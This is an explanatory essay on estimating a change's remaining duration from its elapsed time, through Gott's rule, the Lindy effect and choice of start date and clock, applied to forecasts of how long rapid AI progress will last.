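# Estimating How Much of a Rapid Change Remains from How Long It Has Lasted

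## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The "middle of the curve" argument is a way to estimate how much longer a change will continue when the only thing known about it is how long it has lasted so far. People use it during a change whose causes they do not understand well enough to forecast from. If they know roughly when the change began, they can make a first estimate that it will take about as long again to stop or slow down.

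Suppose a visitor to New York passes a theatre where the same play has run for two years. She knows nothing else about it and wonders whether it will still be on when her sister visits in eighteen months. The argument gives a middle estimate of two more years, with a wide margin either way, so the chance that the play will still be running then is somewhat better than even.

The large case is fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can reliably complete, and FAI's *empiricists vs extrapolators* puts the doubling time at five to seven months. Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the growth only looked like steady doubling and was about to flatten. On the day their preprint came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the faster trend. The releases were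 evidence against that forecast, but they did not show when growth will slow. In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that most people date the present era of AI to 2019, so someone who distrusts every detailed model of the field should expect, by default, about seven more years of it. This estimate is for the rapid growth, and AI itself could stay around indefinitely.

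### The argument in plain steps

1. The process had a start and will have an end.
2. Nothing marks out the present moment. The person asking did not turn up because the process was just beginning or because it was about to stop.
3. The present is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and the end. This is the typical-moment assumption, also known as the temporal Copernican principle, after the astronomer who removed the Earth from its special place at the centre of things.
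4. The very beginning and the very end are small slices of the whole, so the present is probably in neither. It is also as likely to fall in the first half as in the second, which makes it an even bet whether more time lies ahead than behind.

A moment picked uniformly at random from the life of a process is as likely to land in the first tenth as in the central tenth, so the word "middle" can mislead. The argument supports a weaker claim, that the moment is unlikely to fall near the very start or end because those stretches are short. It also gives an estimate of the remaining time that is as likely to be too high as too low, and the true value could easily be a third of that estimate or three times it.

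In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates the idea with a walker who comes across two geysers. According to its sign, one last erupted 100,000 years ago. If it erupted within the hour, the walker would have arrived in the last hour of a wait of more than 100,000 years, which seldom happens with random arrivals. The other geyser erupted ten minutes ago, according to its sign, and an eruption within the hour seems quite likely. The walker knows nothing about geysers, so the scale of both estimates comes only from the elapsed time.

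"Middle of the curve" is an informal name for this reasoning, and no canonical text sets it out under that name. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, came close to the phrase in a note reproduced on a blog page, *AT&T predicts the future (in 1993)* (2010), where he wrote of an observed technology that "you can expect it to be in the middle of its life". The blogger had earlier asked whether Taleb really expected landline telephones to survive another ten years. Taleb replied that he meant an average across all technologies, and the blogger answered that people make plans about particular technologies and have no use for the average. That complaint is fair for landlines, because in 2010 people knew much more about them than their age, but it is much weaker when someone knows only the age.

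### Gott at the Berlin Wall

J. Richard Gott III, later a professor of astrophysics at Princeton, worked out the cleanest version of the argument on a summer holiday in 1969. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he was standing at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondering how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he knew that the timing of his visit had nothing to do with the wall's history, because he had not come to see it built or torn down.

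Gott divided the wall's whole life into four quarters. A random visit has a 50 per cent chance of falling in the middle two. If he visited at the start of that stretch, one quarter of the wall's life was over and three quarters remained, so its future was three times as long as its past. If he visited at the end, three quarters were over and its future was a third as long as its past. The wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years.

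The wall came down in November 1989, twenty years later and within the predicted range. Gott published the general method in *Nature* in 1993. This success is weak evidence for the method, because any fall between the spring of 1972 and the summer of 1993 would have counted as a success, and by his own reckoning the forecast had an even chance of failing. The example is useful because it shows how little he needed to know to make a forecast.

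### Other cases and inner workings

Gott's forecast is an extreme example of what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out without a model of how this one works. The inside view starts from the plans and causes of the particular case. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people forecast too optimistically because they treat their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

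Their best-known example comes from 1976, when Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school course on judgment and decision making. About a year into the work, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert what had happened to other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up, and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The team stopped discussing the matter, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

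The other curriculum teams were the reference class, the set of cases from which the forecaster treats the present case as a random draw. Planners now use this idea formally in reference class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes as basing a project's forecast on how comparable projects performed. Gott had no other walls to compare, so his reference class was the moments in this wall's existence, and he treated his visit as a random draw from them. If Kahneman's team had used only the year that had already passed, their middle estimate would have been one more year, which is even worse than their own guesses. When histories of similar cases exist, they are better evidence than age, and Gott recommended his formula mainly for things without such records.

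### Priors, hazard rates and averages

Any forecast from age also depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Those beliefs, expressed as probabilities, are called a prior, and revising them after an observation is called updating. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains this with an urn that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in the early nineteenth century. The urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and every proportion is equally likely at first. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. After *n* white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(*n* + 2). That is one half before any draw, one tenth after eight white balls and one hundredth after 98. The urn's contents stay the same, but the long run of white makes a high proportion of black balls improbable.

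A different prior would give different numbers. Someone who has studied tables of human mortality knows how death rates rise with age, and learning that one more stranger has reached fifty barely changes what they know. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Caves (2000) objects that Gott's reasoning ignores such prior knowledge. The dispute over whether that reasoning is valid is largely about what prior it needs.

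A process's hazard rate is the chance that it ends now, given that it has lasted until now. Taleb's comparison of a man and a book, which Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb* (2012) reprints, shows why it matters whether this rate rises or falls. A man of 40 can expect about 44 more years, but at 41 he can expect a little over 43, because his hazard rate rises as he ages. A book that has been in print for 40 years can expect 40 more, and if it survives another decade it can expect 50, because its hazard rate falls. (Taleb adds that each year of survival "doubles" the remaining expectancy, but in his own figures each year adds only one.) The hazard rate of a radioactive atom of a known kind never changes, so its age doesn't help predict when it will decay.

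Ord adds that if an observer does not know which kind of atom they are looking at, its expected remaining life grows with age, as with the urn, because an atom of a short-lived kind would probably have decayed by now. A long past can therefore justify a longer forecast for something that, like the atom, is not getting stronger, and even, within limits, for something that is slowly wearing out.

"About as long again" could also refer to either of two averages. Suppose five plays have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 weeks left to run. The median, the middle value, is 3 weeks. The mean, the total divided by five, is 20 weeks, because one long run pulls it up. Many durations follow this pattern, with many short ones and a few enormous ones, so the median and mean can differ greatly. Taleb (2011), *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, uses the mean, so a ten-year-old technology lasts another ten years in expectation.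 Gott's reasoning gives the median. Ord points out that the two versions cannot both hold at every age. If a book's mean remaining life always equals its age, the median for a 40-year-old book is only about 17 years. If the median always equals its age, the mean is infinite. Alexander writes that a process continues about as long again "on average", but his geysers and his arithmetic follow the median version, so the median is the safer reading of the seven years.

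### Exponential growth and S-curves

The "curve" in the argument's name is usually a graph of growth. Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If cases of a disease double every week in a town of 1,000 people, 1 case becomes 512 in nine weeks. The total cannot double again because only 488 people are left to infect, so new cases dwindle and the total levels off. A curve that grows exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling is called an S-curve. Its standard form is the logistic curve, or sigmoid.

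Early on, a logistic curve is very hard to tell apart from an exponential. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already filled, so at 10 per cent of the ceiling, growth is 10 per cent slower than a pure exponential, a difference that ordinary noise in the data can hide. The bend becomes plain only near the halfway point, where the growth rate has dropped by half. Someone looking at an early stretch of the graph can be sure that a ceiling exists and still have almost no idea how high it is.

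Technologies are harder to forecast from elapsed time, because one S-curve can follow another. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example. Each generation of engine improved until it neared its limits, and then a new kind replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind. An engineer and an economist could have predicted that. Alexander advises understanding the process wherever possible and using elapsed time only where that understanding is insufficient.

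### Where the name "Lindy" comes from

Alexander calls his default "Lindy's Law". The name comes from a 1964 article in *The New Republic* by the journalist Albert Goldman, about the show-business people who met at Lindy's, a delicatessen near Broadway, to discuss who was succeeding and who was finished. Goldman wrote that a television comedian's life expectancy was "proportional" to his exposure, but his explanation implies that more exposure shortens it. He reasoned that a comedian has a limited stock of material and uses it up quickly on a weekly show, but can last for decades by sticking to guest appearances.

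In *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name "Lindy" for a different idea, that however much a person has produced so far, their work will on average continue for "an equal additional amount". *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) retells his accompanying parable. In a cemetery for poets and scholars who died young, each monument carries half of a book, a column or a tool. The old groundskeeper tells visitors to take the halves literally, because promise and accomplishment are equal in a young life.

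Ord doubts that Goldman, or the regulars at the delicatessen, had the same principle in mind as Mandelbrot, and this doubt seems well founded. If a comedian has a fixed stock of jokes, using them leaves fewer for later, whereas in Mandelbrot's version past output is a reason to expect more.

Taleb popularized the idea in *Antifragile* (2012). He moved it from careers to things with no natural expiry date, such as books, technologies and ideas. His broad version, the Lindy effect, is that the longer such a thing has survived, the longer it can be expected to continue. "Lindy's law" is the narrow version, in which remaining time equals elapsed time. Taleb's boundary between perishable and non-perishable things is not exact, since Ord finds the broad effect among many insects and frogs, whose hazard rates fall over much of their lives.

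Gott reached his rule separately and, as far as Ord could find, never mentioned Lindy. People now often treat the two ideas as one. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, Alexander uses "Lindy's Law" to estimate the wait for the next discovery as big as the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer appeared nine years earlier, so he expects the next such discovery in about nine more.

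### The order of the steps

Someone who wants to make or check a numerical estimate for the AI case can begin with the arithmetic that turns seven elapsed years into a middle estimate and a range. The figure of seven years depends on the chosen start date, and Alexander also considers 2017. It also depends on the choice of clock, the unit in which a forecaster counts progress through the change. Counting computation used or researchers employed instead of years would give other answers. The next step is to examine the prior on which the arithmetic depends and whether it suits the case.

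The forecaster then needs to convert remaining years into remaining change, because seven more years of steady doubling would bring far more change than the previous seven. The forecaster should also ask whether 2026 is a typical moment in the process, and then add what is known about the process itself, such as chip supply, spending and the pace of new methods. The last step is to check the forecast against the record of earlier forecasts made in the same way.

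## Calculating the remaining time from the elapsed time

Gott's forecast for the Berlin Wall used quarters of the wall's life, but any other fraction works too, and most people can do the general formula in their heads. In this formula, *a* is the elapsed time, *r* is the remaining time, and *T* = *a* + *r* is the whole duration.

1. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the life of the process, then the share already over, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The chance that this share is *x* or less is therefore *x*. For example, the chance that a quarter or less is over is one quarter.
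2. If the share is *x* or less, then *a* is at most *x* × *T*, so *T* is at least *a*/*x*.
3. Take the elapsed time away from both sides, and *r* is at least *a* × (1/*x* − 1).
4. Write *Y* for the multiple 1/*x* − 1. It follows that *x* = 1/(1 + *Y*).
5. Lines 1 to 3 describe one event in different words, so its chance stays the same throughout. The chance that the process lasts at least *Y* times its elapsed time again is 1/(1 + *Y*).

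The last line is Gott's rule. With *Y* = 1, it gives a chance of one half that the process will last at least as long again, and with *Y* = 3 it gives one quarter. The visitor outside the New York theatre wanted to know whether a play that had run for two years would last another eighteen months. Here *Y* is 0.75, so the chance is 1/1.75, or 57 per cent. It is often handier to calculate the chance that a process of age *a* ends within the next *b* years, which is *b*/(*a* + *b*). For the play, this is 1.5/3.5, or 43 per cent.

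Caves accepts this algebra but disputes its use. Line 1 describes someone who does not yet know the age of the process, and he argues that once they learn the age, the forecast depends on their prior.

### From one number to a range

A 90 per cent range for the remaining time leaves out the first and last twentieths of the process. At the end of the first twentieth, the remaining time is 19 times the elapsed time. At the start of the last twentieth, it is one nineteenth of the elapsed time. Gott had used a 50 per cent range in Berlin, but when he published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he used 95 per cent, the usual standard in science. A 95 per cent range leaves out a fortieth at each end.

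| Chance that the range holds | Slice left out at each end | Remaining time as a multiple of elapsed time | For a trend seven years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/4 | 1/3 to 3 | 2.3 to 21 years |
| 90% | 1/20 | 1/19 to 19 | about 4 months to 133 years |
| 95% | 1/40 | 1/39 to 39 | about 2 months to 273 years |

The median for the seven-year-old trend is seven more years. Each range extends above and below the median by the same factor, so it covers more years above the median than below. The lower end of the 50 per cent range is less than five years below the median, and the upper end is 14 years above it.

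Published figures sometimes give the total duration and sometimes the remaining time. Gott's 1993 paper puts the total lifespan of the human species between 0.2 million and 8 million years, including the 200,000 years already past. Gott's later account for general readers gives the same forecast as a remaining time of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years, so the lower figures differ by a factor of forty.

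The 90 and 95 per cent ranges are too wide to be much use in the AI case. Hardly anyone in the dispute expects the trend to stop within four months or last more than 133 years, so the 90 per cent range excludes almost no one's view. The 50 per cent range, from late 2028 to 2047 if the calculation starts in May 2026, is more informative, but by design it is wrong half the time.

### Why "on average" has to mean the median

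In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander expects a seven-year-old trend to last seven more years "on average". This can only be a median, because the mean remaining time under Gott's rule is infinite. A process has one chance in ten of reaching ten times its present age, one in a hundred of reaching a hundred times, and so on. Each tenfold range of durations is ten times longer and ten times less likely than the one before, so each adds the same amount to the mean, and the ranges have no upper limit. For a seven-year-old trend, each adds about 16 years. If a forecaster counts every run of more than a century as exactly a century, the mean remaining time is 19 years. With a cap of 1,000 years it is 35, and with a cap of a million years it is 83. Because the mean depends on the cap, it is no use as a forecast.

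Ord points out that, in practice, the mean of a distribution like this depends on durations far longer than any observed, which some new phenomenon could easily prevent. The median and the 90th percentile are much less affected.

The choice of average also changes the short-run forecast. Gott's rule belongs to the Pareto family of distributions, in which the chance of surviving past a given age is inversely proportional to that age raised to a power, α. For Gott's rule α is 1, so the chances of reaching three and four times the present age are 1/3 and 1/4. For the mean remaining time to equal the elapsed time, as in Taleb's version, α must be 2, and those chances fall to 1/9 and 1/16. A seven-year-old trend would then have a median remaining time of 2.9 years and a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years. Alexander gives 22 per cent, the figure for α = 1.

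### The geysers and the 22 per cent

Gott's rule gives the chance that each of Alexander's two geysers will erupt within the next hour. For the one that last erupted 100,000 years (about 877 million hours) ago, the chance is about one in 877 million. For the one that erupted ten minutes ago, it is 60/(10 + 60), or 86 per cent, and the median wait is ten more minutes.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, credits the philosophers Monton and Kierland with a similar, earlier example, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. They argue that the astronaut should expect a geyser ten minutes into its eruption to stop sooner than one ten years in. The calculation is the same for Alexander's signs, which time the quiet spell before an eruption, because in both cases the traveller arrives partway through a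 stretch of unknown length.

The same formula gives Alexander's figure for AI. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2) = 1 − 7/9, or about 22 per cent. He admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI. Nobody has a collection of AI eras whose lengths could follow one. The 22 per cent is therefore a degree of belief suited to someone who knows only the trend's age, and nobody has measured how often such trends end.

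Alexander's rule for a mysterious trend concerns the time until it "changes shape", which can mean bending upwards as well as flattening. He mentions that AI progress could accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If the 22 per cent chance of a change within two years includes some chance of acceleration, the chance that progress slows in that time is below 22 per cent.

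Alexander wants to shift the burden of proof to people who answer every projection of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He grants that this is true, but it doesn't indicate when progress will slow. Critics who have a model of AI progress can present it and defend the date it implies, but those who treat the field as a black box have only the elapsed time to go on, which gives an even chance of seven more years.

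This argument works well against anyone who goes from "it must flatten" to "it will flatten soon" without giving a reason, but it is less one-sided than the essay makes it sound. By the same rule, someone who expects the trend to end within ten years has a 59 per cent chance of being right, and someone who extends the exponential for another twenty years has only a 26 per cent chance. Both need a reason to be more confident than that. Alexander also frames the dispute around whether AI will reach some alarming level of ability, and the rule can't be applied to that question until someone estimates how soon the trend would reach that level.

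### The wait for the next paradigm

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also in Astral Codex Ten, applies the rule to a gap between discoveries. Some researchers think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. They conclude that AGI must be far away because it requires a new paradigm. Alexander names Yann LeCun, who expects that paradigm to come from elsewhere within deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), and Gary Marcus, who expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

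Alexander asks how large the missing discovery would have to be, and then how long ago the last one that size was made. The median wait is nine years for a discovery on the scale of the transformer and 16 years for one on the scale of modern deep learning, which dates from about 2010.

He warns against halving the median to get the 25th percentile, the wait that has one chance in four of being long enough. The rule instead gives a third of the elapsed time, since *b*/(*a* + *b*) equals one quarter when *b* is a third of *a*. That is three years for a discovery on the scale of the transformer and a little over five for one on the scale of deep learning. He concludes that even people who think LLMs are a dead end should give a 25 per cent chance to the breakthrough arriving within three to five years, which is about as soon as many believers in LLMs expect AGI.

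The essay leaves out the long waits that the same rule allows. The rule gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for a new transformer, until after 2053, and more than 48 years for a new deep learning, until after 2074. The argument refutes the claim that a new paradigm is certainly far off, but it supports a very long wait as much as a short one.

The result also depends on how much has to change. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the 2022 technique of training models on human feedback, which led to chatbots, and the 2024 technique of having models reason at length before they answer. If the missing advance is only as big as one of those, the same arithmetic gives a median of four years for the 2022 technique or two years for the 2024 one.

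Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the rule implies, and calls the rule "a useful upper bound". He answers the objection that the easy discoveries come first by saying that the number of researchers usually grows fast enough to keep the gaps between discoveries roughly constant, and that it has grown faster in AI than in any other science. He also expects little delay between a discovery and its use, because he argues that the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and that the computing power now exists. These are plausible reasons to shorten the estimate, but they come from knowledge of the field, not from the elapsed time. The median is not an upper bound, because under the rule half of all waits are longer.

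### How the forecast moves

A forecast from Gott's rule changes as time passes, even without other new evidence. Each year that a process continues adds a year to the median remaining time, so the median end date becomes two years later. In May 2026, the AI trend was seven years old and its median end date was May 2033. If the trend is still running in May 2027, it will be eight years old and the median end date will be May 2035.

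Gott's forecasts for human spaceflight show the same movement over a longer period. When he published the rule in 1993, the programme was 32 years old, so the median end was 2025. In 2006 it was 45 years old, and he gave it an even chance of lasting at least another 45 years, to 2051. The median had moved 26 years later in 13 years, only because the programme had continued.

The revisions are consistent with one another. A trend aged seven has a 7/8 chance of reaching eight, and a trend aged eight has an 8/14 chance of reaching fourteen. Multiplying these gives 1/2, the original forecast's chance of a trend aged seven reaching fourteen. In Caves's hazard-rate formulation, Gott's rule follows if the hazard rate is always one divided by the age. That rate is about 14 per cent a year at seven years and about 7 per cent at fourteen.

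The rule's estimate of the remaining time grows with the elapsed time, so it is longest just before the process ends and can't warn that the end is near. In the summer of 1989, the Berlin Wall was 28 years old, and the rule would have given a median estimate of 28 more years. The Wall fell that November.

### What the months since May 2026 can confirm

Seven months after Alexander's essay, measurements of AI progress are mixed, but none shows that progress has stopped. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues for some abilities, but models remain weaker at work that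 needs judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Other measures give conflicting results. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been improving almost twice as fast as before, for reasons that METR considers uncertain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that performance on real work lags far behind benchmarks. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times those that OpenAI's models manage inside the company, and 41 times those at Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. Whether the trend has kept its shape therefore depends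 partly on the measure used.

Suppose that the trend was seven years old at the time of the forecast and has continued for another seven months. The chance that it would end within those seven months was 7 months divided by 7 years and 7 months, which is one in thirteen, or about 8 per cent. The trend had about a 92 per cent chance of surviving, so the forecast was very likely to pass this test.

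Survival was also likely under a more pessimistic forecast. A sceptic who in May 2026 gave the trend an even chance of ending within two years, with a constant hazard rate, would have given it an 82 per cent chance of surviving the seven months. Someone who began by thinking Gott's rule and this sceptic equally likely to be right should now favour the rule by only 53 to 47. A sceptic who gave the trend an even chance of ending within six months would have given it only a 45 per cent chance of surviving, so the odds in that comparison move to about two to one for the rule. The odds against the two-year sceptic would reach three to one if the trend continued until about the end of 2030.

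## Choosing the start date and the clock

Every figure for AI so far uses a 2019 start date and measures duration in years. Gott's rule doesn't determine the start date or the clock, so a forecaster has to choose both before doing any arithmetic. Together, these choices can change the median remaining time for AI from about seventy years to six months.

### Four start dates for AI

Several of the landmarks Alexander lists in the development of current language models could serve as the start date. The table applies the rule to four of them, counting up to May 2026 and treating neural networks as about 70 years old.

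| Start of the count | Elapsed time | Median end | 50% range for the remaining time | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling era (2019) | 7 years | 2033 | 2.3 to 21 years | 22% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2035 | 3 to 27 years | 18% |
| Modern deep learning (about 2010) | 16 years | 2042 | 5 to 48 years | 11% |
| First neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | about 2096 | 23 to 210 years | 3% |

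Alexander also writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI has improved dramatically since at least GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which he dates to 2017. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. The transformer, the design it uses, dates from 2017, which may explain the error. Counting from GPT-1 gives a median of eight more years.

Whether the start date is 2017, 2018 or 2019 hardly matters, because the choice moves the median by at most two years and the 50 per cent range is already almost 19 years wide. Starting in the 1950s instead of 2019 multiplies every figure in the row by ten.

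All four rows can be right at once because they describe different things. Engineers may go on using neural networks for decades after language models stop improving. It is a mistake to use the age of one thing to forecast the end of another, as in arguing that the present pace of progress should last another 70 years because neural networks are 70 years old.

A forecaster who can't decide between two start dates can average the probabilities they give. Suppose 2019 and 2010 seem equally plausible as the start of a trend. The chance that the trend lasts at least *r* more years is then the average of 7/(7 + *r*) and 16/(16 + *r*). That average is one half when *r*² = 7 × 16, so the median remaining time is 10.6 years. With two equally plausible dates, the median is always the square root of the product of the two elapsed times.

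### What makes a date a real start

Alexander says that the median wait before a mysterious trend changes shape is the time since it last changed shape. This suggests that the start date has to mark the same kind of change as the end the forecaster is trying to predict. The date of a famous discovery qualifies only if the trend changed shape then.

The computation used to train AI systems shows such bends. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months once deep learning took hold. They place another change in late 2015, when companies began to train large models that needed 10 to 100 times more computation. Counting from late 2015 gives a median end in late 2036. They don't place a boundary at 2017 or 2019, although a change in 2019 would have had only a few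 years to show up.

Computation is an input, and the trend in what AI systems can do might have changed pace at some other time. The series most often used to track that trend is METR's measure of task length, whose earliest model dates from 2019. That is only when the measurements start, though it may be part of why 2019 feels like a beginning. If the trend was already running by then, it is more than seven years old and the forecast is too short.

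Recent landmarks also tend to seem more important than they will later. Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten has two entries before 2010 and four from 2010 onward (2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024). Discoveries may have sped up, but a historian in 2060 might also merge the last three entries into one. In that case, the most recent dates are poor starting points, and forecasts that begin from them are too short.

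A forecaster can guard against picking a convenient start date by setting the rule for it in advance. One such rule is to count from the last time the doubling time changed by a factor of three. Under that rule, the count for the computation series restarts around 2010, when the doubling time fell from 20 months to six.

### What counts as the end

If a threefold change in the doubling time starts an era, a threefold change in either direction also ends it. An era with a six-month doubling time would end if the doubling time rose to 18 months or fell to two, but not if it rose only to nine.

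Even for the Berlin Wall, the result depends on how the end is defined. Gott's 1993 paper, as Bostrom (2002) quotes it in *The Doomsday Argument*, defined the end as the moment when the wall is destroyed or no visitors remain to see it, whichever comes first. People usually date the end to November 1989, when the border opened, which falls within Gott's 50 per cent range. But long stretches of the wall still stand in Berlin and tourists still visit them, so on a strict reading of "destroyed", the wall outlasted the range, which ended in 1993.

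Alexander's two essays of May 2026 use different end points for AI. In the essay on sigmoids, the end is a change in the shape of the trend. In the essay on paradigms, it is the next discovery as big as the transformer. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms have kept progress going when older ones ran out, so the second event could prevent the first. He expects that if scaling ever stalls, the leading companies will spend a few months trying out ideas they already have and then carry on from where they stopped. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether a stall of a few months counts as an end.

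### The same rule on a different clock

We can measure progress through a process in years or in any other quantity that keeps accumulating, such as people born, money spent or computation used. Gott's rule depends on the ratio of remaining to elapsed time, so changing the unit from years to minutes makes no difference.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend a stronger property, which they call scale invariance. Suppose a visitor forecasts how long a geyser will keep shooting, then finds that she misread the stopwatch beside it, which shows years rather than minutes. If she knows nothing about geysers, she should keep the numbers in her forecast and replace "minutes" with "years". They add that the forecast should not depend on whether she came on a Monday or a Tuesday. Neither condition covers a switch to a clock that speeds up relative to years,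 and the rule gives inconsistent forecasts under such a switch.

Suppose we apply the rule to the total computation used in AI since the trend began, and this total doubles every six months. The doubling time is illustrative, based on the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for training computation.

1. The chance that the final total will be at least 1 + *Y* times the present total is 1/(1 + *Y*).
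2. If the trend lasts *r* more years, the total doubles 2*r* times, so it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 2*r*.
3. The trend therefore lasts at least *r* more years exactly when the final total is at least that many times the present one, which means that 1 + *Y* equals 2 to the power 2*r*.
4. The chance of lasting at least *r* more years is 1 divided by 2 to the power 2*r*.

For six months, *r* is 0.5, and the chance of lasting that much longer is one half. The median remaining time is therefore one more doubling, or six months, whereas counting in years gave seven years. The chance of lasting two more years is 1/16.

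The contradiction comes from the typical-moment assumption. If the trend will last 14 years in total, seven years is exactly halfway, and 14 of its 28 doublings have happened. The computation used by then is about 1/16,000 of the final total, or 0.006 per cent. A moment drawn at random from the years therefore has an even chance of falling in the first 0.006 per cent of the computation, so the present can't be a random draw from both the years and the computation.

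Other clocks give answers in between, as the next table shows. The row for research effort assumes, again as an illustration, that the number of researchers doubles every three years and that the count starts in 2019.

| Clock | Median remaining time | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 7 years | 22% |
| Number of doublings of computation (14 so far) | 14 doublings, or 7 years | 22% |
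| Total research effort, with researchers doubling every three years | 2.5 years | 42% |
| Total computation, doubling every six months | 6 months | 94% |

The second row agrees with the first because steady doubling adds one doubling every six months. Counting doublings means using a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples. While growth is exponential, a logarithmic clock advances at a constant rate relative to the calendar.

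The start date also hardly matters on the computation clock, because the total fourteen doublings ago was so small that including what came before barely changes the count. A start in 2010 gives the same median of six months. The forecast also doesn't lengthen as the trend ages, so on this clock a trend has an even chance of ending in the next six months whether it is two years old or twenty.

### Births instead of years

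The choice of clock has just as large an effect on forecasts of human survival. Gott's forecast, which uses calendar years, gives humanity between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years at 95 per cent confidence. The philosopher Bostrom explains that anyone applying this reasoning to humanity should instead use a "population clock", which advances by one with each birth. Because the population has grown, a randomly chosen person is more likely to have lived late in human history so far than a randomly chosen year is to fall there.

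He takes the number of births to date as about 60 billion, which gives a 95 per cent range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. To turn that into years he needs a forecast of the future population, which the rule can't provide. If the population levels out at 12 billion and people live about 80 years, there are 150 million births a year, and humanity has a 75 per cent chance of ending within 1,200 years. The median is then 400 years, compared with 200,000 years when the clock is calendar time, and the 95 per cent range runs from 10 years to about 15,600.

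Bostrom thinks Gott's version of the argument fails because it ignores everything else people know about the risks. Whether or not he is right, two people who accept the rule and agree on the facts about the past can still disagree by a factor of 500 about the future.

### DeBoer's count of years

The choice of clock was the main issue in a 2024 exchange between the essayist Freddie deBoer and Alexander. DeBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* responded to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had been predicting that AI would soon transform the world. While Gott asks how long something will last, deBoer asks how likely it is that the most important period in human history falls within one particular lifetime. Like Gott, he spreads his uncertainty evenly over a clock, and he uses the calendar as that clock.

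DeBoer takes the human species to be about 250,000 years old and assumes it will last another 50,000, which he calls conservative. Harari might live for 100 of those 300,000 years. DeBoer gives this share as 0.33 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.033 per cent, or one in 3,000, which makes his argument stronger. He calls it a very bad assumption that this short period is special. He adds that people are especially bad judges of this because everyone sees the world from inside their own life and has a motive to think it matters. He doesn't rule out that the present is special, but he wants extraordinary evidence for it.

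DeBoer also anticipates two replies. To the argument that so many people are alive now that the present deserves extra weight, he says that people exaggerate this and only about 7 per cent of all the humans who have ever existed are alive today. To the argument that technology is moving unusually fast, he answers that the great changes, such as electricity, sanitation, motor vehicles, flight and the germ theory of disease, came between about 1830 and 1970, and that growth has fallen sharply since.

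### Alexander's three clocks

Alexander replied to deBoer in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. After correcting the arithmetic, he checks whether past events were spread evenly over calendar time. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false. That happened within deBoer's lifetime, as did what Alexander calls the biggest climate shock in 300,000 years. If such events were spread evenly over calendar time, the chance of each falling within his lifetime would be about one in several thousand.

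These checks are weaker than they look because Alexander picked both events after the fact, and the events are not independent, since both follow from the same industrial growth. He concedes in a footnote that a warming about 130,000 years ago was larger, though much slower.

The two changes he goes on to use as his standard, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, provide a better check. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so both fell within the last twentieth of our species' 250,000 years. If such changes were equally likely in every year, the chance of both falling that late would be about one in 400. This is good evidence against using calendar time as the clock for large economic changes.

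Alexander's positive proposal, which he says is loosely based on one by Toby Ord, is that different events belong to different clocks.

- **Years.** Large asteroids strike without regard to what people are doing, so the chance that the biggest asteroid in human history hits within a given 100 years is 0.03 per cent. Here he says deBoer is completely right.
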